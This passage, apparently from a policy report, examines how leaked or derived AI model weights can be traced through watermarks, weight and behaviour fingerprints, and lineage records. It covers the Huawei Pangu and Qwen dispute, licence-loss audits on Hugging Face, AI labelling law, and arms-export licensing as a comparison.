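Models shared with a restricted group have leaked. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within days it was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed from the weights that Miqu descends from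 Llama 2, but their test could not have shown who leaked it.

Recipients can try to defeat these marks by comparing their copies, since any difference between two copies must come from the marks. To counter this, Nasery and colleagues put each secret question into a random selection of the copies. Suppose there are 2,048 questions and each copy has a 24.3% chance of containing any one of them. Three conspirators will have about 29 questions in common (2,048 × 0.243³). Their copies give the same answers to these questions, so comparing the copies does not reveal them. An innocent recipient's copy will contain only about seven of the 29, so the developer can tell it from the conspirators' copies.

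This defence becomes much harder as the group grows. Nasery and colleagues prove that a number of questions roughly proportional to 2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹ is enough against K conspirators. The value of that formula rises from 648 for three conspirators to 500,000 for five. They expect conspiracies to stay small because running K models at once costs K times as much.

Recipient-specific marks fail for more basic reasons when a model is public. The developer would have to make a different file for each of millions of downloads, and would often not know who was downloading. One person could download many copies under different names and compare them. Anyone could also post their copy on another website, and everybody who downloaded it there would have the same mark. The marks would also be pointless if the developer published the unmarked original, since people could use that instead. Liu and colleagues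 assume that the developer keeps it secret.

Even when weights are released to a restricted group, the mark identifies only the first recipient. That recipient may have leaked the weights, or hackers may have stolen them. American gun traces have the same weakness because they normally end with the first retail buyer.

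## How reliable is a fingerprint as evidence?

In tests on ordinary derivatives, the best fingerprints identify the right parent almost every time. But these tests are small and mostly use models whose makers disclosed where the weights came from. Nobody has shown that false matches, in which unrelated models are identified as related, are rare enough for a search of every public model. In a dispute, a false match can do more harm than a missed match, because it may amount to an accusation of copying.

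### Tests on models with known parents

Xu and Sheng, who compare models by their refusal vectors, tested 76 popular Hugging Face derivatives of six well-known base models, including quantized, fine-tuned and merged models. A program compared each derivative with all six bases and picked the most similar. It picked the right family all 76 times, whereas random guessing would have been right about 13 times.

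The true parent was always among the six, so the test didn't show whether the program can recognize when none of them is the parent. An investigator looking at an unfamiliar model needs to know that too. Xu and Sheng suggest rejecting any match that scores below 0.2. In their comparison of eight independently trained models, all 28 pairs scored 0.03 or less. This is encouraging, but 28 pairs is a small sample.

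*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that combines four published kinds of weight fingerprint. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte model, so a scan takes about two minutes. In tests on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent, it identified every parent correctly. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families. The tool reports a match only if it estimates the probability of a relationship at 90% or more. The lowest estimate for a true parent was 94%, and the highest for an unrelated model was 66%. Between 50% and 90%, the tool labels the evidence suggestive and gives no verdict. Bin Adil and Aamir made it cautious because they consider a false accusation the worst mistake it could make.

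The networking company Cisco tested its own Model Provenance Kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated. The kit was right about 107. It found 51 of the 55 related pairs (93%) and made no false matches. The four pairs it missed all involved drastic changes to a model, such as cutting it from twelve layers to four and halving their width, or replacing its whole vocabulary. Some of the unrelated pairs were deliberately difficult, including one with Open LLaMA, which has the same design as Meta's Llama but which other developers trained from scratch.

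The kit can also classify two models as related based only on identical technical specifications. It compares the weights only when the specifications are inconclusive. Anyone who relies on a match should find out which comparison produced it.

### Changes that weaken a match

The refusal-vector scores give a rough idea of how much each change weakens that fingerprint:

| Change to the model | Similarity of refusal vectors |
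|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.97–0.99 |
| Adapter (a small trained addition to the weights) | 0.80–0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merging | 0.67–0.79 |
| Removal of safeguards | 0.47–0.50 |
| Pruning (deleting many of the weights) | 0.29–0.34 |
| No relationship | −0.02 to 0.03 |

The pruning scores come from one pruned model, which Xu and Sheng compared with other descendants of the same base model rather than with the base itself. Even this model scored far above the unrelated models.

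Fine-tuning has much less effect on fingerprints taken directly from the weights, because it changes each weight only slightly. Chen and colleagues used the overall size of the weights in each layer to compare four base models with five official chat or reasoning versions of them, and every pair scored 0.997 or higher. They also report that this fingerprint survives quantization, pruning and merging.

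Fingerprints are harder to match after heavy retraining. *FNF*, the method borrowed from brain imaging, still linked Llama 2 to descendants trained on up to 700 billion further tokens, though Liu and colleagues found that the scores fell. The program finds 64 groups of units in each model, compares every group in one with every group in the other, and reports the best of the 4,096 results. The best of so many comparisons could look good even for unrelated models, so the score means little unless unrelated pairs are scored as well.

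Merging models does not necessarily hide their parents. The developer of Monarch-7B published its recipe, which mixed three parents in the proportions 36%, 34% and 30%. *modelDNA* estimated 37%, 35% and 29% from small samples of the weights, but did not certify the model as a merge, partly because two of the parents were so alike. The method also needs the true parents on its list of candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of another model off the list, the tool assigned 44% of the model to a grandparent.

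*modelDNA* found no match between SOLAR-10.7B, which has 48 layers, and the 32-layer model its developer expanded to make it, though the tool warned that the number of layers differed. This is a limit of one tool, since *FNF* and some other methods can compare models with different numbers of layers. Distillation is a more basic problem, because a student model trained from its own random initialization inherits no weights to compare.

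People make all these changes for ordinary reasons. Someone determined to remove a fingerprint can succeed, even when the fingerprinting method was one that researchers had believed to be robust. The lack of a match is therefore weak evidence that a model is original, just as a missing serial number doesn't show that a gun is legal.

### When investigators see only the answers

Results get much worse when investigators can query a model but not examine its weights. Xu and Sheng compared five methods on 48 derivatives. The three that use weights or activations identified the right base model every time. The other two rely on secret questions and answers planted in the model, and they succeeded 52% and 58% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because these two are watermarks rather than fingerprints, and they fail whenever later changes to the model remove the planted answers.

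*TokenPrint* compares the words that models consider most likely to come next, so it needs no planted answers. Wu and colleagues tested it on 32 models. A pair from the same lineage group scored higher than a pair from different groups about 90% of the time, or 87% when the test used only the five most likely words for each prompt. This is far better than chance, but the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlap too much to prove whether a single pair is related.

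Wu and colleagues also ranked 33 candidate parents for each of five DeepSeek models whose true parents were known. The true parent came first once and second four times, each time behind another model from the parent's developer, such as a chat version of the parent. When they removed the true parent from the list, a model from the same developer still came first in all five cases.

A model's answers can often identify the family it came from but not the exact parent. If a company offered a suspicious model only as an online service, a family match might help persuade a court to order access to the weights.

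### Why a rare error still causes many false matches

Hugging Face had 2,142,823 public model repositories in October 2025. Suppose that an investigator searches all of them for derivatives of one model, and that the test wrongly matches one unrelated model in 10,000. The expected number of false matches is

2,142,823 × 1/10,000 ≈ 214.

Each search for another model would produce about 214 more false matches, and that number grows as the website adds repositories. Bin Adil and Aamir put the total at 2.9 million repositories by July 2026, which would mean 290 false matches per search. The real number would be somewhat lower, because many repositories hold image generators or other models that an investigator could quickly rule out.

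The reliability of a match depends on how many real derivatives exist. If there are 5,000 and the test finds them all, 96% of the matches are correct (5,000 of 5,214). If there are only 50, 19% are correct (50 of 264). The same test would therefore flag mostly innocent developers in a search for descendants of an obscure or recently leaked model.

An error rate of one in 10,000 is also much lower than anyone has shown for these tools. *modelDNA* made no errors in 107 comparisons, but a tool with a true error rate of 2.8% would still have about a 5% chance of achieving that. At 2.8%, a search of Hugging Face would produce about 60,000 false matches. Researchers would need about 30,000 error-free comparisons between unrelated models to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. Bin Adil and Aamir themselves ask readers to take their perfect score as "no errors at this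 scale".

The shuffle test has the advantage that its false-match rate is calculated instead of estimated from a benchmark. With 99 shuffles, its lowest possible p-value is 0.01, which would still allow about 21,000 false matches in a full search of about two million comparisons. But the faster version, which pairs up the hidden units, gives related models p-values so small that an investigator could set a far stricter threshold and expect no false matches in the same search. This holds only if the test's assumptions are correct.

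False matches would probably also cluster. Most public language models descend from fairly few base models. If a test wrongly matched one company's base model with another's, it would probably match thousands of the second model's derivatives too. So a few searches might produce thousands of false matches while many produced none.

A second test can remove most of the false matches. If it also had an error rate of one in 10,000, and its errors were independent of the first test's, the 214 false matches would fall to 0.02. But two tests that use similar features of the weights would often make the same mistakes, so a different kind of evidence, such as the models' behaviour or the developer's records, would help more.

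A match is much more convincing when an investigator already suspects one particular model, perhaps because a former employee has reported it. The investigator makes only one comparison, so a match with a one-in-10,000 error rate would be strong evidence. A DNA match is likewise stronger evidence against someone police already suspected than against a stranger they found by searching a huge database.

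### What does "derived from" mean?

Even a correct match does not settle a dispute if the two sides disagree about what it means for one model to come from another. Cisco reports that licensors, standards bodies, researchers and AI companies define this differently, so two reviewers can defensibly reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

Cisco has proposed a definition of its own, which it calls the Model Provenance Constitution. A model is derived from another if any of these conditions holds:

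- Its training started from the other model's trained weights.
- It learned from the other model by distillation.
- Someone produced it by a mechanical change, such as quantization, pruning or merging.
- It is an exact copy.
- A chain of such steps connects the two.

The document lists nine ways in which one model is derived from another in practice, and eight kinds of resemblance that do not count as derivation. Two models can share a design, a vocabulary and a training objective, or even start from the same random seed, without one being derived from the other.

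Fingerprints and Cisco's definition can disagree in both directions:

| Pair of models | Derived, by Cisco's definition? | What a fingerprint may show |
|---|---|---|
| Two sizes of Qwen, each trained from scratch | No | A match with *FNF*, which looks for families |
| Llama 2 and Open LLaMA | No | No match with Cisco's kit |
| Two Pythia models trained on identical data | No | Very similar answers with *TokenPrint* |
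| A teacher and a student with its own random start | Yes | No match in the weights |

Liu and colleagues count their method as successful when it recognises Qwen models of different sizes as relatives. Using that result to prove copying would be wrong under Cisco's definition, which excludes models that merely belong to the same series. A model does qualify if it was derived from another in its series, as Llama 3.2-3B was when Meta cut it down from a larger Llama model.

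Cisco's most debatable choice is to include distillation in its definition. The definition is based on the history of the weights, but a distilled student model need not inherit any of its teacher's weights. There is good reason to include distillation, since a student can pick up its teacher's faults, but the definition then covers relationships that comparing weights cannot detect.

The definition also has no minimum share. If someone's fine-tuned model is merged four times in a row, each time in equal parts with another model, only a sixteenth of that person's changes remain. The result still counts as derived. This may suit a security team looking for an inherited flaw, but a court deciding on compensation would probably want to know how much remained.

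Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence: documents in which the developer names the parent and the method, technical checks such as matching hashes or comparing weights layer by layer, and outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. "Widely cited" is a weak test, because a sensational accusation can attract many citations even if it is false.

Cisco treats the models as independent when the evidence is ambiguous. It argues that a wrong match can immediately lead to a legal claim or a security alert, whereas a later audit may catch a missed one. This makes sense for licensing disputes, but less so for someone searching for copies of a dangerous model, because a missed copy might cause serious harm before any audit, while a false match might take only an hour to check. The threshold for a match should therefore depend on how the result will be used.

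### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Alibaba's Qwen?

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released an open model called Pangu Pro MoE, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub. The group claimed that Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a model from its Chinese competitor Alibaba, rather than training it from scratch.

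In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) allege "upcycling", in which a developer copies parts of an ordinary model into a larger one with many specialised subnetworks, then trains it further. To test this, they measured the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in four matrices from the attention part of every layer, which relates each word to the others. This gave four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves so that only their shapes mattered, then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves.

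The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Among the twelve models compared, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and Qwen models scored between 0.4 and 0.9 with each other. The method also found close similarities in several cases of known descent, including Qwen1.5-MoE, which was upcycled from a smaller Qwen model.

As further evidence, zhangxinyue (2025) reports that Huawei's published code contained a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team. The notice shows that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but a developer can reuse code without using the weights that came with it.

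Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the claim on July 5, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab acknowledged using open-source code but said it had followed the licences and marked the code properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. By then the analysis had disappeared from GitHub. A user called sweetsky123 reposted it in *LLM-Fingerprint* and added comparisons of other parts of the two models, which also looked alike.

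Correlation is a loose way to compare curves, because any two that rise steadily will score highly, even if neither is a copy of the other. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 have a correlation of 0.98. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, which partly answers this objection, but twelve models make only 66 pairs, and many of the models were Qwens. Yoon and colleagues also gave no false-match rate.

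The person who reposted the analysis conceded that one or two kinds of overlap can be coincidence, and that some other models overlap in the third and fourth matrices, where Pangu and Qwen were most alike. Without those two matrices, the average falls to 0.90, which is about the top of the range within the Qwen family.

Chen and colleagues later tested the same statistic on a wider set of models. Scores for models from the same series overlapped with those for models of independent origin, so the statistic is not a reliable test of whether two models merely share a training recipe. However, base models and their fine-tuned versions all scored at least 0.999, which helps the accusers because it shows that the statistic does pick up common descent. Pangu's score was lower, but trillions of tokens of further training could explain that.

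Directly comparing the weights or hidden units would have been more convincing than comparing how widely the weights were spread. Both models were public, so outsiders could have made such a comparison. Bin Adil and Aamir regret that no neutral party could rerun the numbers, and recall that people argued for days about a figure of 0.927 before anyone showed the usual range for unrelated models.

On this evidence, the accusation was worth investigating but remains unproven. Huawei could probably have settled it by releasing copies of the model saved early in training, which would show whether the weights began as random numbers. Investigators tracing a gun often need the maker's records to settle the matter too. In September 2026 Huawei released the training code for a later model, openPangu-2.0, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026),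 but that code doesn't show where the earlier model's weights came from.

### NVIDIA's Nemotron models

*Models Don't Have Passports*, a 2026 study by Cisco and its research partner VAIL, avoided this problem by using models whose origins were already known. NVIDIA's Nemotron series includes some models built from Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and some from NVIDIA's own, and NVIDIA publishes which is which. The study checked whether fingerprints could distinguish these origins. Cisco used its kit to compare the models' weights, while VAIL compared their behavior.

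Each team counted how many of the models most similar to the Qwen-based Nemotrons were Qwen models. If ancestry left no trace, Qwen's share of these similar models should roughly match its share of the whole catalogue.

| | Cisco (weights) | VAIL (behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the catalogue | 184 | 1,159 |
| Qwen's share of the catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen's share of the closest neighbours | 20.9% | 28.1% |
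| Ratio | 1.74 | 1.89 |

With both methods, Nemotrons built from Qwen weights had the most Qwen neighbours, followed by those built from NVIDIA's own weights and then those built from Llama. As a control, the teams looked at models from Google and Meta, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, and did not find the same consistent excess of Qwen neighbours.

The agreement between two such different methods is good evidence that, across a group of models, descent from Qwen remains detectable after NVIDIA's further training. But an investigator who judged a single model by its neighbours would often be wrong, because even for the Qwen-based Nemotrons, more than 70% of the closest neighbours by either method were not Qwen models. The teams also knew the ancestry in advance. A blind test, in which they had to sort unlabelled models by parent, would better indicate how the methods would perform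 in a real dispute.

The study also cannot fully separate inherited weights from other influences. Cisco warns that models can behave alike because they share training data or a teacher model, and describes similarity as "evidence, not causal proof". Such an influence might explain why the Nemotrons built from NVIDIA's own weights had more Qwen neighbours than those built from Llama.

Cisco could check its results only because NVIDIA had published each model's parent. Cisco notes that developers of open models still don't disclose this information consistently.

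## Who would keep the records?

A serial number is of little use without a record of where the gun went, and a model fingerprint has the same weakness. It can show that one model probably descends from another, but investigators need a record to learn who made the new model, when, and on what terms. Many models have such records, but uploaders mostly write them voluntarily, and nobody routinely checks them.

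### What uploaders write down

Anyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can add a model card, a page that describes the model and its training. The card has a field for the model's parent, but Bin Adil and Aamir point out that this field is optional and unverified. Hugging Face has asked volunteers to help fill in missing entries by hand.

According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), more than 60% of the models on the site have no card, and only 8% give licence details. Probably more than 60% name no parent, since an uploader can write a card and leave the parent field blank. Some of these models have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch.

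Popular models also have gaps in their records. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of those on the site. The study used a tool to turn what each uploader had published into a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's components, licence and known limits. Every list had the required basic structure, but this mostly identifies the model, so it is little evidence of effort by the uploader. Descriptions, limitations and safety information were often missing or thin.

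Large developers don't do much better on provenance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documentation of ten leading model families from 2025, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of watermarks or other provenance methods as a safety measure. Some developers may use these methods without documenting them.

### An audit of two million repositories

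*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens to one kind of record, licence terms that forbid harmful uses such as surveillance or malware, as people build on each other's models. Fine-tuning preserves most of a model's weights but doesn't carry over its licence terms, so each new uploader has to restate them.

The audit covered all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and a direct parent. The researchers' program read the parent field and tags first, then looked for phrases such as "fine-tuned from" in the model card and for clues in the model's name. They checked its results against GPT-5's reading of 417 repositories. By that standard, about 94% of the links it reported were right, and it found about 94% of the links that existed. A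 derivative whose card and name give no hint of a parent won't appear as a descendant, so the records are probably worse than the audit suggests.

A second program scored the text of each licence for restrictions. A reference to an acceptable-use policy earned 1 point. In a passage that forbids something, a serious term such as "weapon" earned 1.5 points and a milder one such as "spam" earned 0.4. A licence needed about 1 point to count as restrictive, so one serious term or three milder ones were enough. If an uploader named a well-known licence without including its text, the program scored the standard text. In a test on 200 licences, it found 81 of the 89 restrictive ones and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 111.

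The audit's main measure of loss is the share of a restricted model's descendants that still show a restriction. This share roughly follows the curve

share after n steps = 0.5^(n/1.31),

so it halves every 1.31 steps of derivation. The curve gives 59% after one step, 20% after three and 2% after seven. These are fitted values rather than direct counts, but the curve matches the data closely.

A model that lacks its parent's restriction may still have a clear licence record, because its uploader may have stated a more permissive licence, rightly or wrongly. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how many models were auditable, meaning that an outsider could work out from public evidence which terms apply. They took 1,916 restricted models with no recorded parent and their 133,812 descendants within ten steps. A descendant is unauditable if its own licence or an ancestor's is missing or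 unrecognised, or if it merges models with conflicting terms and little evidence of how to reconcile them. A model whose licence contradicts its parent's still counts as auditable, because an auditor can see the contradiction.

Only 38% of models are auditable one step from the source. The share is sometimes above 50% between two and four steps, then falls to 26% at six and 9% at seven. Unlike the share of visible restrictions, it does not decline steadily.

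The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable, because the first counts a model once for each restricted model it descends from, while the second counts each model only once. A model can also both show a restriction and be unauditable, for instance because its other parent has no licence.

Xu and colleagues call seven steps the "governance horizon" because that is where the auditable share first falls to 20% or below. But 62% of models already fail at the first step, so a threshold of 40% would put the horizon at one step. These early failures matter more in practice than later ones, since most descendants are only a few steps from their source.

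### Why declarations beat inheritance

Xu and colleagues simulated three rules that Hugging Face could adopt to fill in missing licences. Under the first, a model with no licence inherits the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under the second, it inherits terms only if its ancestors agree, which gave nearly the same results. The third requires a declaration for every model. Models inherit terms where they can, and the platform records the rest as restricted. The table shows the average horizon, in steps, when a rule applies to only some of the models with missing licences.

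| Share of missing licences the rule reaches | Inherit the strictest terms | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | over 30 | over 30 |

At 75%, results ranged from seven or eight steps to more than 30 across runs, so the averages in that row are only a rough guide.

Declarations do better than inheritance because some models have no licence to inherit. Suppose someone merges model A, which has a restrictive licence, with model B, which has no licence and no known parent. An inheritance rule can't fill in B's licence, so the merged model and everything built on it can't be audited. A declaration rule gives B an entry. Xu and colleagues consider models like B the main obstacle. But such models can't be the whole problem, because inheritance also worked once it reached every model that had something to inherit,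 even though it would still have left B without a licence.

The simulation also overstates the value of declarations by treating any entry as good evidence. If the platform marks B as restricted by default, an auditor knows which terms the platform will apply, but not where B came from or what its author wanted. People who must fill in a form before uploading may also enter whatever is quickest.

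### Do software records last longer?

For comparison, Xu and colleagues studied Python packages, pieces of code that programmers reuse in their own software. They started from packages under the strict GPL licence family and scored the licences of the packages that depend on them, from 1 for the strictest to 0 for fully permissive. The average score was 0.53 for packages one step away, 0.42 at two steps, and between 0.30 and 0.42 at three to five steps. Only 80 packages were six steps away, too few to draw much from.

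Xu and colleagues conclude that openness itself doesn't make records disappear. A software package includes a machine-readable list of the other packages it needs, and it may not work if that list is wrong. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, usually works just as well if its model card never mentions the model it was built from.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison supports it less than it appears to. It measures how strict the licences are, not whether anyone can audit them, and strictness also fell by nearly half at the first step. It may be more telling that Python packages rarely lack a licence.

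In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast among models, datasets and applications labelled with common permissive licences, which allow reuse as long as people keep the licence text and copyright notice. Both were present for 74.2% of the applications on GitHub but only 3.2% of the models on Hugging Face. Even when a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications that used it preserved its notice. The record of a model's origin can therefore be lost when somebody builds it into a product, even if every earlier uploader kept the licence text and notice.

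### Fingerprint databases

Fingerprints could fill some of these gaps and catch false entries. In June 2024, for example, investigators showed that the Llama3-V project had largely copied another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

The existing databases are small. Bin Adil and Aamir have fingerprints of 37 base models and have published a family tree of 55 models, out of 2.9 million repositories. Cisco launched its database with about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers. The databases cover more models than they list, because a derivative can match its base model without an entry of its own. But a model descended from a base outside the database will have no correct match.

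A much larger database looks feasible. Each of Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints takes up about 1.5 megabytes, so 2.9 million would need about 4.4 terabytes, less than the weights of Kimi K3. At two minutes each, making them would take one computer 11 years or a hundred computers about 40 days. These estimates are rough because many repositories hold other kinds of models or use file formats that the tool can't read.

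Comparing the fingerprints is harder. There are about 4.2 trillion possible pairs among 2.9 million models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes tracing lineage across the whole site as infeasible with current methods. Comparing every model with just 150 base models would take 435 million comparisons and would usually identify a model's family, but not the chain of fine-tuned and merged models in between. Fingerprints of image generators have the same limit. For 18 generators with a documented family tree, *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.46 between the distance between two fingerprints and the number of steps between the models.

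A registry would also need a way to correct its mistakes. *DistDNA* (2026) warns that false attributions are especially likely to do harm when the true model is missing from the database. It recommends that in serious cases, a behavioural match be backed by documents or a comparison of weights before anyone acts on it, and that the accused be able to contest the match. Somebody would have to hear those appeals, which could easily cost more than running the software.

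### Platforms, developers and governments

Gun records are spread among several keepers. Makers and dealers hold some, governments hold others, and INTERPOL's iARMS adds reports of lost and stolen guns. Model records could have a similar division of labour:

| Record-keeper | What it could record | What it would miss | Nearest equivalent for guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform | Uploads, accounts, declared parents, fingerprints | Files shared elsewhere | Licensed dealer |
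| Developer | How it trained its own models | What strangers do with them | Manufacturer |
| Government | What its law requires people to report | Foreign and unreported models | National register |
| International body | Links between other keepers' records | Whatever they don't share | iARMS |

Hosting platforms are in the best position to keep records of lineage because they already have the files, upload dates and accounts. They could fingerprint each model on arrival and ask the uploader to explain any mismatch with the declared parent. Federal law requires American gun dealers to keep sales records. A platform that voluntarily imposed similar requirements might lose uploaders to a less strict competitor, so the system probably needs a law or an agreement among the main platforms. The rule that gun companies hand over their records when they close would also be worth copying, because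 so much of the evidence is on one company's website.

Developers know most about their own models. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on retraining DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a registry that keeps a record of each of five stages, from training to evaluation. One copy of each record goes in a central file and another is stored beside the weights or results it describes, so someone who receives the weights can check their history even if the central registry is offline. But the next person to modify the model can leave out the record, just as they can leave out a signature. Cisco reports that organisations that fine-tune downloaded models often don't keep a clear record of their changes.

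Governments can compel people to report, which platforms and most developers cannot do. But a national gun register covers only one country's guns and often contains owners' names, so foreign police have to request an entry and wait for an answer. A register of model lineage doesn't need to list owners, and most of its contents would already be public, so every government could keep a complete copy.

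An international body may therefore be less necessary for models than for guns. Governments refused to create even a small clearing house for gun traces. For models, a common format and a few public copies of the records might be enough, though a neutral party would still be useful for assessing disputed matches, such as the one involving Huawei's Pangu.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep some records, but the European Commission's *Article 53* doesn't mention naming the model that a new one was derived from. Developers must document their training and testing for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties don't apply to models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public,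 unless the model poses "systemic risks". For most such models, the summary is the only record developers must publish under Article 53.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models with systemic risk, including open-source models, must also notify the Commission. This could give the EU a list of the most powerful models, but it would include few of the models derived from them.

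Hobbyists seem to be outside these rules. The Act applies to developers who place a model on the market, defined as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition. Someone who fine-tunes a model for fun and uploads it probably isn't engaged in commercial activity, and hobbyists presumably make a large share of derivatives.

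The Act's marking rules apply to what AI systems produce. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video, including open-source systems, must make the output detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks, according to the DPO Centre. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) generally calls for two marks, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Ordinary text needs only the watermark because it can't carry metadata, and very short text needs neither. The code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, the European Commission reports. Companies that only publish models may sign, but the legal duty falls on providers of systems.

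These marks would do little to help a trace because they have to show only that an AI system produced something, not which copy of which model did.

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, also deal with output. They require online services to put visible labels on many kinds of generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata that include the provider's name or code. The hidden labels could lead investigators to the service that produced an image, but the measures don't create a record of which model descends from which.

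### Possession and descent

Gun records track who has each gun, so a successful trace ends at the point of diversion. In the earlier example of the rifle in the smuggler's van, that point was the theft from the army of country D, which was entitled to the rifle.

Anyone may download a public model, so even a complete list of everybody who had a copy would contain no unauthorised holder. Some licences do exclude certain users, such as companies above a certain size, but these exclusions don't separate safe users from dangerous ones. Records of a public model can therefore show only which models people made from it.

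Suppose police search a criminal's computer and find a model that somebody has fine-tuned to write malware. Good lineage records might lead them to the account that uploaded this version, then to the merged model it came from, and finally to a well-known base model. They would learn who made the dangerous change, the closest equivalent to a point of diversion, but not how the criminal got the file. The base model's developer may have done nothing wrong.

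Descent records may be more useful in the other direction, from a parent to its descendants. If researchers discover a hidden flaw in a base model, a register could list the models that may have inherited it. The 1,916 restricted models in the audit had 133,812 descendants, an average of about 70 each, which is far too many for most developers to find by hand. This would work like a product recall, except that nobody could force users to stop running the model. Unlike gun tracing, which is aimed at people who don't want to be found, it would mainly help people who want to know about the flaw.

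Records of who holds a model's weights can still work before the weights become public. Meta had a list of authorised holders for its first LLaMA model, so a copy held by anyone else was evidence of a leak. Once the weights were public, the list could at most help Meta find the person who leaked them.

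## Can the transfer of weights be controlled as arms transfers are?

Export licensing works because a government can refuse a transfer before the weapons leave the country. The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, sets the main global rules for these decisions. Licensing can't stop the spread of weights that are already public, but a government could require a licence before a developer publishes weights or a company sends closed weights abroad. The United States issued a licensing rule for closed weights in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later.

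### What the Arms Trade Treaty requires

The treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms, from tanks and warships to small arms. Its preamble, in the copy held by the International Committee of the Red Cross, recognises that states have a legitimate interest in acquiring arms to defend themselves. The treaty therefore regulates the arms trade, mainly through five articles, without trying to end it.

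Article 6 bans some transfers outright. A state may not authorise a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or certain other international obligations, or one where it knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Knowledge is a high standard, and a government that only suspects such use can move on to the next test.

That test is in Article 7, which applies to exports that Article 6 doesn't ban. The exporting state has to assess whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether someone could use them for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. It then considers measures that could reduce the risk. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the export.

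The treaty does not define "overriding". The campaign group Control Arms (2026) reports that governments have compared the term with the European Union's standard, under which members refuse exports that carry a "clear risk" of serious violations. The two standards could lead to different decisions. If officials thought there was a 30% chance that a police force would use new rifles against protesters, they might well call that a clear risk. A government that read "overriding" to mean that the risk must outweigh the sale's benefits to security could still approve it.

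Article 11 requires exporting states to assess the risk of diversion, in which the arms end up with someone other than the intended recipient, and to consider ways to reduce it. These can include refusing the licence. But diversion isn't among the consequences listed in Article 7, so a high risk of it does not by itself oblige a state to refuse.

Article 12 requires states to keep records of their export licences or actual exports for at least ten years, half the period in the International Tracing Instrument. Article 13 requires each state to report on its control system, and then to report its exports and imports every year by May 31. These reports "may exclude commercially sensitive or national security information", according to the text reproduced by the Stimson Center (2025). The treaty has no inspectors and no penalties for states that break it.

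### One export licence, step by step

Suppose a company in country E wants to sell 3,000 rifles to the police of country F. The steps in this example follow the national systems and UN guidance described in *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls* (Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues, 2026).

The company first gets an end-user certificate from F. The certificate names the exporter and the police force, describes the rifles and their purpose, and is signed by a responsible official. F usually also promises not to pass the rifles on without E's permission. The company sends the certificate to E's licensing office with the contract number, the route and details of its earlier exports.

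The office then checks that the certificate is real, normally by contacting the authority that supposedly issued it. Forged certificates have long been used to divert arms, but not every country guards against them. In national reports from 2014 to 2024, 112 states reported requiring end-user certificates for small-arms exports, 90 reported verifying them before a transfer, and 72 reported having measures to prevent forgery or misuse.

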